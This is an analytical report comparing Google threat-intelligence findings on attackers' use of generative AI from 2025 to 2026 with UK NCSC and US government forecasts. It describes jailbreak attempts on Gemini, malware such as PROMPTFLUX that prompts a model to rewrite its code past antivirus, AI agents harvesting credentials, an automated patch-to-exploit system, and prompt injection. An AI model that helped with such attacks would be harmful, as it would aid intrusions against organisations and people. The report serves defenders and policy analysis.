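# Google's reports on attackers' use of AI compared with UK and US government cyber threat assessments

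## How Google and governments learn what attackers do with AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or sound on request. Hackers use it much as other people do, to look things up and get programs working, but also to write deceptive emails and malicious software (malware). Since January 2025 Google has published a series of reports on what hackers do with these tools. Over the same period the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and several US agencies have issued assessments and warnings on the subject. Google and the agencies get their information in different ways, so a comparison of their findings has to start with those differences.

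### The bodies

The Google reports come from the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the unit that tracks hackers. Google's guide to its election protections in Canada describes GTIG as a combination of its Threat Analysis Group and Mandiant Intelligence. Mandiant investigates break-ins for paying clients, and Google signed a $5.4 billion deal to buy it in 2022. According to The Stack's *What's in a name*, the two teams' schemes for naming hackers merged only in July 2026, so the same group may have different names in older and newer reports. Much of GTIG's work concerns state-backed groups, which are hacking groups that work for or with a government. Security professionals often call them advanced persistent threats, or APTs.

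The NCSC describes itself as part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. It advises British organisations on cyber defence and takes incident reports from them.

The United States has no single counterpart. The FBI investigates computer crime and hears from victims. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend civilian government networks and critical national infrastructure, the systems a country depends on, such as power, water, hospitals and finance. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. The Director of National Intelligence oversees the intelligence agencies and publishes a yearly assessment of threats to the country. American agencies also sign joint warnings with their partners in the Five Eyes alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). *UK faces ‘unprecedented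 rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) mentions one such warning, a June 2026 alert on AI.

### The stages of an attack

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) breaks an attack into several activities. The attacker begins with reconnaissance, which is research on the target to find a way in. The next step is often social engineering, which means manipulating somebody into giving up a password or opening a file, most commonly through a phishing email. The attacker also needs tools, either malware or an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Once inside, the attacker spreads from the first machine to others (lateral movement) and copies data out (exfiltration). For each activity, the NCSC separately estimated uplift, the capability that AI adds to what the same attacker could do without it. GTIG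 sorts its cases by MITRE ATT&CK, a more detailed public catalogue of techniques, but the outline is much the same.

A zero-day is a software flaw that has no fix yet. Once the software's maker issues a fix, the flaw becomes a known vulnerability, which remains dangerous on systems whose owners have not updated them. Discovering a zero-day usually takes skill or money. A known vulnerability is already public, but attackers have to exploit it before owners update their systems. The time between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days by May 2025, according to the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. Evidence that AI helps attackers exploit known vulnerabilities faster is not evidence that it finds new flaws, or vice versa.

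### What Google sees and what it has to infer

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, drew on Mandiant's investigations, activity on Google's AI model Gemini, and GTIG's research.

Google's most unusual source is Gemini itself, because once GTIG has linked an account to a hacking group, it can study what the group asked for. For example, GTIG quoted a prompt in which a state-backed group told Gemini to act as a router security expert and look for flaws exploitable without logging in. Investigators who arrive after a break-in rarely get such good evidence of intent. Google can also observe malware that queries Gemini while it runs. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, sends a description of the phone's screen to a Gemini model and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe.

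A prompt doesn't show whether the attacker used the result. As of May 2026, GTIG had found operators of propaganda campaigns asking Gemini for articles and other material, but had not found the results in circulation. Many requests that are useful to attackers also look innocent. In TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, Alex Delamotte of the security firm SentinelOne commented on Google's first report. She pointed out that Chinese groups had obtained code for reading Windows event logs, which is not malicious in itself. GTIG would learn very little from a request like that unless it already suspected the person behind the account.

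Google learns from Mandiant what attackers did inside a victim's network, but only for organisations that called Mandiant in. Some malware samples come from VirusTotal, a Google service that scans suspicious files and whose collection is also used in the threat-intelligence product that Google sells. On a sales page, Google says that it stops 100 million phishing attempts a day and that its protection covers 1.5 billion email accounts and 4 billion devices, but blocking a phishing email does not reveal whether a person or a model wrote it.

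Google sees much less of what attackers do with other companies' models. It does not hold the prompts that people type into Claude or ChatGPT, and a model that an attacker downloads and runs on his own computers leaves no account records with anybody. Some groups blur the picture on purpose. GTIG described one Chinese group using a relay program that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, in which case Google would presumably see only the share of the traffic that reaches Gemini. This is a serious gap, because attackers seem to be moving into it. In November 2026 the NCSC attributed the lower cost and greater speed of recent attacks largely to ready-made attack software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", in words quoted by Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. (The resellers offer illicit access to commercial models.)

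Google's figures on Gemini misuse cover only Gemini. Google ranked Iranian groups as the heaviest Gemini users among state-backed hackers in 2024 and reported little Russian use. These findings don't show which country's hackers used AI most, because a group that preferred a rival's model would have ranked low.

GTIG also reports on AI use outside Gemini. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 16 November covers "Gemini and other non-Google tools". Without the prompts, though, analysts often have to infer AI use from the code. The most important example so far is a zero-day exploit that GTIG found criminals had and described in May 2026. GTIG did not think the criminals had used Gemini, but it had "high confidence" that they had used some AI model to find the flaw and turn it into a weapon. The script was full of tutorial-style comments, and it had neat help menus of the kind common in models'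 training data and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. GTIG also cited the flaw itself as evidence, because it was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic about whom to trust, and language models are better at spotting such mistakes than conventional scanning tools are.

The traces are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a chatbot to write the code. The type of flaw adds a little evidence that a model found it, but human researchers find logic errors too. An attacker can remove most of what GTIG looks for by deleting the comments and tidying the code, so counts of AI-written malware are probably too low and probably overrepresent careless attackers.

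### How the NCSC reaches a judgement

The NCSC combines classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. It gave the same list in January 2024, in May 2025 and, in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, in November 2026. Intelligence agencies can in principle learn what a hostile group is planning or building before it attacks anyone. Google would learn this only if the group used Google's services or attacked a Mandiant client.

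But outsiders cannot check the government's work. When the minister Pat McFadden presented the May 2025 assessment, he said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", as Tech Monitor reported, but the public received only its conclusions. The document names no hacking group and describes no incident, whereas GTIG's reports include group names, prompts and code samples that other researchers can examine.

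In place of evidence the reader gets a disciplined vocabulary. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, which sets rules for British intelligence analysts, requires them to separate judgements based on information from those that rest on assumptions alone. The NCSC's 2024 forecast, for example, openly assumed that no breakthrough in "transformative AI" would occur during the period. Analysts must also express likelihood through the probability yardstick, a scale that ties ordinary phrases to ranges of probability. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the official ranges, all of them approximate:

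| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts express likelihood in words because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would suggest more precision than they have. Some of the phrases are stronger than they sound; for example, a "realistic possibility" means nearly an even chance.

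In May 2025, for example, the NCSC judged it "unlikely" that anyone would develop "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" in the period "to 2027". On the yardstick, that means a probability of roughly 25% to 35%. If the NCSC's probabilities are sound, about three in ten unrelated events that it calls "unlikely" should happen. A single fully automated advanced attack within that period would therefore count only mildly against the NCSC's judgement. It would count much more heavily against a forecaster who had called such an attack a "remote chance", which is at most a fifth of the probability the NCSC gave.

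The judgement is also narrower than it looks. An attack that ran by itself from start to finish would not settle whether the judgement was right unless the attack was also "advanced", which the assessment's glossary does not define. It is also unclear whether "to 2027" means the start or the end of that year.

British analysts are supposed to state their confidence in a judgement as well as its probability. They rate confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis and how complex or fast-moving the subject is. An analyst may call an event unlikely on solid or very thin evidence, and a judgement based on thin evidence can change quickly. The published assessment of May 2025 has no confidence ratings, although it warns that "technical surprise is likely". Readers also can't safely assume that everything the NCSC publishes follows the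 yardstick. The summary of the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its annual review, calls AI "unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors". On the yardstick, that would mean a chance of about 30% that AI will fundamentally change those goals, which is probably higher than the writers intended.

### Different products

GTIG mostly reports what has already happened. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), dated 12 February, covered the last quarter of 2025, and *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), dated November, described a shift over the preceding year. The NCSC's assessments are mostly forecasts over a stated period. The first covered two years from January 2024, and later ones ran to 2027 and 2028. If GTIG finds few cases of something, that does not refute an NCSC forecast that it will become common, at least until the forecast period ends.

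The division is loose. GTIG draws trends from its cases, and trends are partly predictions. The NCSC has also begun to report what it observes. In November 2026 it described a "marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI, and said organisations in several sectors had reported the use of agentic offensive frameworks. This is software, often built for authorised security testing, in which AI models plan and run the steps of an attack. Such reports are more useful than forecasts for comparison with Google's, because both then describe the same months.

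The scope differs too. GTIG covers influence operations, in which people use coordinated deception, such as fake accounts, to sway online audiences. The NCSC's 2025 assessment covers only intrusion into computer systems. GTIG works to protect Google and its users and customers worldwide, while the NCSC focuses on threats to the UK.

### Interests and independence

Google sells both AI and protection against hackers, which gives it opposite reasons to slant its reports. It benefits if readers believe that Gemini's safeguards work, but also if they worry about attacks. The January 2025 report stressed that the safeguards worked, and on the same day Google's president of global affairs called for government policies to help American AI companies keep their lead. GTIG's report of 16 November 2026 appeared on the same day as Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop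 defense* (2026), which presented the finding that attackers were turning to autonomous attacks alongside a product, Google AI Threat Defense. These incentives don't make the findings false, but specific cases that other researchers can check, or that embarrass Google, such as malware that runs on Gemini, deserve more trust than general statements about a new era of threats.

The NCSC has no product to sell, but because its job is to warn, it will usually suffer more for missing a threat than for overstating one. Its use of industry knowledge is a bigger problem for the comparison. Its assessments do not name the companies that contribute, but Google is an obvious candidate because it can see how people use Gemini and what Mandiant finds in its cases. If the NCSC reaches a conclusion partly because Google's analysts reached it first, their agreement adds little evidence. British officials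 drew on industry openly in November 2026, when they cited the surge in flaws that software makers were finding and fixing as evidence that AI was transforming the field. Google is one of the largest software makers. Agreement means more when the two sides use plainly different evidence, as when victims report incidents to the NCSC and GTIG separately finds the same methods in the prompts of hackers using Gemini.

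## What Google reported from January 2025 to November 2026

GTIG published six reports on attackers' use of AI in this period, in January and November 2025 and in February, May, September and November 2026. In the first, it found hackers using Gemini to help with ordinary work. In the sixth, it described software that used newly published security fixes to break into systems without a person directing each step. The evidence for the stages in between varies considerably in quality.

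### Help with ordinary work

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) covered how state-backed groups used Gemini during 2024. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) found that the groups worked faster with Gemini but had not developed any new capabilities. They mostly used it to do research, fix code, and write or translate text for particular audiences. Some tried to get round Gemini's safeguards, usually by pasting in public jailbreak prompts, but GTIG reported that these attempts failed.

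Attackers' use of AI differed by country. Iranian groups, the heaviest users, researched defence organisations and individual experts and wrote material for phishing. Chinese groups also did reconnaissance, but they asked more about what to do after a break-in, such as how to move through a network and avoid detection. North Korean groups drafted cover letters and researched jobs, and GTIG connected this to the country's practice of placing IT workers in foreign companies under false identities. Russian groups made few requests, mainly for help with code, such as rewriting publicly available malware in another programming language. GTIG suggested that they might be avoiding a Western service whose operator could monitor them.

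Some attackers' use of AI has changed little. In September 2026 GTIG described an Iranian group, Calanque Ion, using Gemini and other tools to find email addresses, translate text and write lures in local languages, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The group also tried to reverse-engineer software with AI, but most of its uses were similar to those in the January 2025 report.

### Malware that calls a model

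In November 2025 Google's GTIG reported that attackers were no longer using AI only for productivity gains, but were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". The new malware contacts a language model while it runs and receives code or commands in return. Security software often recognises malware by its fixed code, so a program that could keep changing its own code would be harder to catch.

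GTIG's main examples were PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. PROMPTFLUX prompted Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. PROMPTSTEAL queried an openly available Chinese model for the commands it needed to collect documents from a victim's computer. GTIG attributed PROMPTSTEAL to the Russian state-backed group APT28, which used it against Ukraine. GTIG called this class of malware nascent.

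Several outside researchers thought the samples were too weak to justify the announcement. Marcus Hutchins, known for stopping the WannaCry outbreak in 2017, pointed out that PROMPTFLUX's prompt contained no instructions to Gemini on how to evade antivirus software, and that nothing in the program checked whether the new code worked. The malware's developer had also disabled the function meant to rewrite the code. Kevin Beaumont, another independent researcher, told Ars Technica that the samples showed how slowly attackers were progressing with AI.

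GTIG had already conceded much of this. It described PROMPTFLUX as unfinished and unable to compromise a victim's device, so the critics were mostly disputing the summary. GTIG's head, Joyce, was also more cautious than the summary, writing in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* that attackers are "experimenting with deploying" such malware. PROMPTSTEAL is better evidence for "active operations", because Ukraine's computer emergency team had reported the same malware months earlier under another name. It is less clear what APT28 gained by having the malware fetch its commands from a model. The malware's developer could have written the commands into the program, and fetching them made it depend on an outside service that could cut it off.

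Later samples only partly resolve the objection. HONESTCUE, from the February 2026 report, also requests code from Gemini while running, to get past scanners. In May, Google still called attackers' use of AI to disguise malware "often experimental". Some of that use was crude. Hackers linked to Russia used two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained large amounts of pointless code that a model had written as camouflage. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. In CANFAIL, the model had left comments marking the blocks that did nothing.

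PROMPTSPY, the Android program that sends Gemini a description of the screen, is a stronger case. App layouts vary between phones, and a model can probably handle those differences better than fixed instructions can. PROMPTSPY's operators can also give it new goals, and it can record a victim's PIN or lock pattern and replay it later. But GTIG did not say how many victims there were, and it found no app containing PROMPTSPY on Google Play. The critics seem to have been right about the 2025 samples, and malware that rewrites itself has remained marginal in Google's reports. The more serious cases of 2026 involved AI that attackers ran on servers, outside the malware.

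### Copying models and stealing computing power

Google made more modest claims in its February 2026 report than in the one three months earlier, which had described attackers as having moved past productivity gains. The February report opened with "productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering, and malware development". GTIG had not seen state-backed groups achieve anything that fundamentally changed the threat.

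GTIG's February report paid new attention to distillation, in which someone sends a model large numbers of questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. GTIG attributed this activity mainly to companies and researchers, and described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. By September it was reporting campaigns of over 100 million prompts, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Distillation costs Google money but doesn't break into anybody's network, so this increase is weak evidence about the danger to hackers' usual victims.

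Some attackers do break in to steal AI or the computing power to run it. In the second quarter of 2026 Mandiant investigated several extortion cases in which thieves had taken companies' models, source code and prompts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). One group took a healthcare company's drug research and its in-house AI model, and threatened to publish them unless it was paid. Other attackers ran AI on victims' cloud accounts. In November GTIG reported that some of these victims faced fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and that the total reached $1 million in the worst cases. A suspected Chinese operation ran open models inside the cloud systems it had broken into, which also kept AI companies from monitoring its prompts.

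### The first zero-day attributed to AI

In May 2026 GTIG reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit was a Python script for bypassing two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source system administration tool that GTIG did not name. Well-known criminal groups were planning to use the exploit on many targets at once.

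GTIG based its "high confidence" that a model had helped on the code's textbook style, an invented severity score and the type of flaw. The administration tool did what its developer had written, but it contained an exception that contradicted its own security rule. Google said that leading models were good at noticing such contradictions but acknowledged that they still struggled with the complicated permission systems of large companies.

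The exploit bypassed only the second step of the login, so an attacker would first have had to steal or guess a valid username and password. GTIG told the software's maker about the flaw and thought it "may have prevented" the exploit's use. The case shows that criminals could obtain a working zero-day with AI's help, but nobody has shown that they harmed anyone with this one. SiliconANGLE later called the incident the "first confirmed case" of its kind, which is stronger than GTIG's wording.

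In the same report, GTIG said that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to work through published vulnerabilities and check sample exploits for them. GTIG thought the resulting stock of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI, but did not report APT45 using any of them on a victim. Other hackers experimented with an add-on for Claude containing more than 85,000 past cases from a Chinese platform that rewarded people for reporting flaws. They wanted the model to read code as an experienced researcher would.

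GTIG also saw a suspected Chinese group use two AI agents, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and a large East Asian cybersecurity platform. Agents are AI systems that use tools and decide on their own next steps. These two mapped the targets' systems and tested them for weaknesses with little supervision. GTIG described this as automated discovery and did not report a break-in.

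### Influence operations

GTIG was much less impressed by the use of AI in propaganda. In May it reported that operators from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia were using AI to produce political satire and other material, including posters for printing, but that none of this had given them "breakthrough capabilities". The pro-Russian campaign Operation Overload apparently cloned the voices of real journalists and laid the fake audio over genuine video. GTIG considered this an improvement to an old method, because the campaign had been faking news organisations' branding for years.

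The November 2026 cases were more ambitious. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a commercial contractor using Gemini to help build a system for running more than 100,000 social media accounts from banks of phones in the cloud. Another platform used prompts that specified camera flaws, so that generated pictures would pass for smartphone photos. The 100,000 figure is the capacity the contractor designed for, and it doesn't show how many accounts were in use or whether anyone believed what they posted.

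### Agents that steal credentials

The September 2026 report described the first case in which AI agents did much of the work of a successful crime. A suspected criminal, apparently motivated by money, used them to collect thousands of credentials (passwords and other access codes) in under six hours. The suspect built the system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents fixed their own errors and switched between internet addresses without an operator. Because they worked from inside a victim's cloud account, their traffic appeared to come from a legitimate organisation.

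Accounts differ on how the attacker got into that cloud account. SiliconANGLE reported that he broke in first and assembled the agents afterwards. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the agents also made the initial break-in. SiliconANGLE's version is more detailed and fits better with GTIG's statement, in the same report, that it had not seen a fully autonomous attack on a real target. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026) likewise describes agents handling parts of an attack "under human direction". A Chinese espionage group had tried to go further, using Gemini to design a system that would carry out the early stages of an intrusion by itself. Google disabled the group's accounts while it was still trying to build the system.

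John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, said at the time that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". This is a sensible assumption for network defenders, but GTIG could not have surveyed all attackers to confirm it.

### exploit_agent

Ten weeks later, GTIG reported finding something it had not seen in September, a system it named exploit_agent, on a server that an attacker had left exposed to the internet. When a software maker issues a fix, anyone can compare the old and new code and often find the flaw it fixes. Skilled attackers have long done this by hand. The system used several language models to do it continuously for popular web applications. It then wrote an exploit and launched it at systems whose owners had not yet installed the fix.

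The server also held data stolen from victims, which suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. GTIG did not name a group or a state. Comments in the code were in Russian, but they don't establish who ran the system, since that person may not have written the code.

How much of the attack ran without a human depends on which steps are counted as part of it. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, described an attack with no human involved "at any stage of the intrusion", but the GTIG passage he quotes covers only finding the vulnerability and exploiting it. GTIG's Kelli Vanderlee made the same narrower claim in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), that the models found the flaw, wrote the exploit and used it to get in. The attacker also kept scripts on the server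 for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing web shells, which are small programs that let an intruder return. The published accounts do not establish that AI ran those later steps alone. A person also had to set up the system and give it access to the models.

It is also not known how often exploit_agent succeeded. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google did not disclose the number of victims and that some AI-written exploits failed. The stolen data shows that the operator got into some organisations, but he may have entered some of them without exploit_agent. GTIG found the server because its owner was careless, and a more careful criminal could have been running something similar before September.

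The other cases in the November report were less autonomous. One attacker used CAIRN, an open-source framework, during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Another adapted the PentAGI framework and used it to scan organisations across Asia from late August to early October. Riley reported that such tools were automating separate steps of live attacks. The tools also left conspicuous traces that made them easier to detect, although GTIG expected them to become stealthier. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published by GTIG and Mandiant on 30 October, gave advice on defending against these frameworks.

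Some of the best evidence of speed came from outside Google. In late August, attackers exploited two zero-days in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, researchers had used language models to produce working exploits. Four days after disclosure, the security company GreyNoise tracked a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations and probably used exploits built with AI. In one case, the attacker went from initial access to full administrative control of the network within minutes.

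After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work. GTIG counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August, compared with 11 per month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight per month in 2025. Otto does not report how many of them involved AI, and a single month may not be typical.

Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announced these findings and also promoted the company's AI defence product. One exposed server and a handful of partly automated intrusions show that the technique works, but they are weak evidence for an "era". Matthews quotes a more restrained summary from Hultquist, who said that attackers were for the most part "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". exploit_agent also looked for flaws that software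 makers had already fixed. GTIG thought attackers might find this more efficient than hunting for zero-days, because a fix gives the models much less code to search.

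## What UK and US agencies predicted

In January 2024, a year before GTIG's first report, the NCSC published its first forecast of how AI would affect cyber attacks. It published others in May 2025 and November 2026. American agencies have mostly issued warnings instead, which are harder to check against later events.

### January 2024: more attacks by familiar methods

The NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. It expected the increase to come from improvements to attackers' existing methods. Attackers of every kind were already using AI to some degree, including ransomware gangs, which lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment.

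The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected AI to help attackers most in deceiving people. Models could already write convincing messages without the spelling and translation mistakes that often give phishing away, and the NCSC thought this use was "highly likely" to increase. It also thought AI was "highly likely" to help intruders find the valuable files in large amounts of data. It expected AI to help less with writing malware, finding flaws and moving through networks. AI was "likely" to make existing techniques for these tasks more efficient, but attackers would still need human experts.

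A table in the assessment set out the expected uplift for three classes of attacker:

| Activity | Highly capable states | Capable states, companies selling to states, organised criminals | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Social engineering (including phishing) and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
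| Tools, meaning malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The labels, from lowest to highest, are "minimal", "moderate", "uplift" with no qualifier, and "significant". Hacktivists are hackers with a political cause.

The table shows how much attackers would improve, not how dangerous they would be. A novice who gains a lot may still be far less capable than a government team that gains little, and the NCSC thought highly capable states were "almost certainly" best placed to use AI in advanced operations. Its main concern about novices was that more of them would manage to break into devices and accounts, which would "likely" add to the ransomware threat.

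The row on tools shows a larger gain for novices than for organised criminals. This is puzzling, because the NCSC also considered it "highly likely" that any gains in malware and exploit development would go only to attackers who were already capable. The NCSC may have expected novices to buy tools built by more capable groups, since it described sales of AI-enabled tools by such groups as "almost certain". If so, the row's prediction is hard to test, because a beginner with good malware may have either written it with a chatbot or bought it.

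In the same row, the entry for highly capable states gives a probability instead of an amount. The NCSC believed that AI could generate malware able to evade security filters only if trained on good examples of exploits, and saw a "realistic possibility" that some states had collected enough malware to do this. Throughout the forecast, it treated training data as a limit on what attackers could do with AI. It judged that more sophisticated uses of AI were "highly likely" to remain restricted to attackers with good data, expertise and money, and that more advanced uses were "unlikely" before 2025. This last judgement covered only eleven months of the two-year forecast. The NCSC also saw a "realistic possibility" that these barriers would matter less as better models spread.

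The forecast is also hard to judge because it assumed there would be no breakthrough in "transformative AI". The NCSC defined this as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, and warned that a breakthrough could greatly affect malware and the development of zero-day exploits. But it did not say how much progress would count as a breakthrough. If AI improved quickly and the forecast turned out wrong, a reader could conclude either that the forecast was poor or that its assumption had not held.

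The NCSC offered one test, saying that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would "indicate" that attackers had harnessed AI effectively. The test is weak because attacks can increase for many other reasons. *Risk facing UK widely underestimated*, the NCSC's announcement of its 2024 annual review, reported that the agency's incident team had handled 430 incidents, up from 371 the year before. Those totals can't show how much of the rise, if any, was due to AI.

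In the same end-of-year review, the NCSC expected AI to help defenders more than it would help any adversary. In January it had written that better detection and safer software design would offset some of AI's benefit to attackers, and that working out how much would take more research.

### May 2025: the race to exploit flaws

The NCSC's second forecast focused more on attacking software than on deceiving people. The agency judged it "highly likely" that the most significant development would be AI helping attackers find software flaws and write exploits for them.

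The NCSC was most confident about known vulnerabilities. In 2025 it predicted that by 2027 AI would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting them and shorten the time between disclosure and exploitation, which was already down to days. In 2024 it had thought it "highly likely" that AI would worsen this problem, mainly by helping attackers locate vulnerable devices. The 2025 prediction was stronger and covered the exploitation itself. The NCSC thought it "highly likely" that these changes would increase the threat to critical national infrastructure and its suppliers. It was particularly worried about poorly secured operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

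The NCSC limited its judgement on zero-days to skilled attackers able to build their own AI systems or fine-tune existing models (train them further for the purpose). It judged that AI was "highly likely" to improve these attackers' discovery and exploitation of zero-days. Most other groups were "almost certain" to rely on commercial and open-source models, adapted or not. The wording suggests that the NCSC expected these groups to gain less, though it did not rule out their finding zero-days.

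The NCSC had also come to put less emphasis on training data as a barrier. It still thought that only highly capable states could use AI to its "full potential" in the near term, but that the release of capable open models was "likely" to make it easier for others to build specialised tools.

The NCSC predicted that a "digital divide" would "almost certainly" exist between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that did not. It saw only a "remote chance" that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. This was a safe prediction, because organisations already differed greatly in how well they protected themselves. The NCSC made a bolder prediction that critical systems had a "realistic possibility" of becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, but this applied only if defences lagged behind or stayed as they were.

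The NCSC called fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" to 2027, meaning that skilled people would "need to remain in the loop". It still expected skilled attackers to "almost certainly" continue experimenting with automating parts of an attack, including finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They would also "highly likely" be using AI-enabled automation by 2027 to evade detection and operate at larger scale. An attack in which software found and exploited a flaw by itself, and a person then took over, would therefore fit the forecast.

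The NCSC thought it "highly likely" that criminals would increase their use of AI too. It expected the skilled ones to focus on bypassing the safeguards on AI models and on commercial penetration-testing tools, which security staff use to look for weaknesses in their own systems. They could then rent the results to novices. Companies that sell hacking services and software would "almost certainly" add AI to their products.

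The second forecast covered attacks on AI systems themselves, which the 2024 one had left out. The NCSC wrote that organisations would "almost certainly" give attackers more to target as they connected AI to company data and industrial equipment. One method of attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model instructions that make it misbehave, sometimes by hiding them in a document it will read. The NCSC also thought that developers rushing to release a leading model might neglect security.

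The NCSC's central claim was that AI would increase the number of attacks, but it was slightly inconsistent about how likely this was. In its key judgements, it wrote that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of intrusions more effective and efficient, "leading to an increase in frequency and intensity". The body of the assessment called an increase in volume and impact "highly likely", which is one step lower on the yardstick. Tech Monitor reported that McFadden gave the claim without a probability when he presented it, saying AI "is going to increase" the frequency and intensity of attacks.

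### 2026: critical infrastructure by 2028

The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, previewed the next forecast in a lecture in mid-2026. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC believed that by 2028 attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in legacy (outdated) technology at scale. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* said instead that hackers "will" do so. The 200 attacks in its headline took place in the first five months of the year, and Horne linked them to hostile states but did not present them as AI attacks.

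The third assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, followed in November and covered the period to 2028. The NCSC also published its annual review on 3 November, which had a chapter on AI. The judgement that got the most attention was that attackers were "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical national infrastructure by 2028. Another was that China, Russia and other states were "highly likely" to "routinely use AI cyber to achieve their geopolitical goals" by 2028 (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). The NCSC also called it "almost certain" that AI would act as a force multiplier, and "highly likely" that it would increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile operations.

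A fairly routine attack could fulfil the ransomware judgement. Hospitals count as critical national infrastructure, and criminals have been attacking them with ransomware for years. The attack would not have to succeed or cause a power cut. "AI-powered malware" could mean several things. A program that queries a model while it runs, as PROMPTSTEAL does, would clearly qualify. If ordinary ransomware written with a chatbot's help also counted, the forecast would be so easy to fulfil that a probability of 80% to 90% would look low.

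Headlines made the forecast sound more certain and less specific. The headline of the NCSC's press release, *Cyber chief*, described the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", without mentioning ransomware or probability. The Straits Times' headline, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), was similar, although the article gave the full judgement. The phrase "within two years" suggests that the forecast period, "by 2028", extends well into that year.

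The NCSC still expected AI mostly to improve existing methods. According to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), it judged that AI would more likely enhance existing tactics than "find brand new vulnerabilities". The NCSC probably meant something closer to its 2025 wording, "novel threat vectors" (new ways to attack), because it already expected AI to help find new flaws that year. The IT Nerd's *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028* (2026) also lists vulnerability discovery among the activities that the NCSC said AI was speeding up.

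The review's figures support the emphasis on familiar methods. In the year to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through phishing, remote services, applications exposed to the internet or misuse of valid accounts. AI can help attackers with all four, so the figure is weak evidence of how many used it.

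The forecasts became more specific between 2025 and 2026, while their overall direction changed less. In 2025 the NCSC predicted an increased threat to infrastructure, which is difficult to measure. In 2026 it predicted a particular kind of attack by a particular date. It had previously stressed that only the most capable states could get the full benefit of AI, and it now expected several states to use AI routinely. These judgements are compatible, because a state can use AI every day without using it especially well. Horne said that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against British infrastructure and was the best positioned to do so.

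In the mid-2026 lecture, Horne judged it "likely" that old technology would be exploited at scale. The November judgement of "highly likely" requires only a single ransomware attack, which is a much easier condition to meet, so the stronger wording does not show that the NCSC had become more worried.

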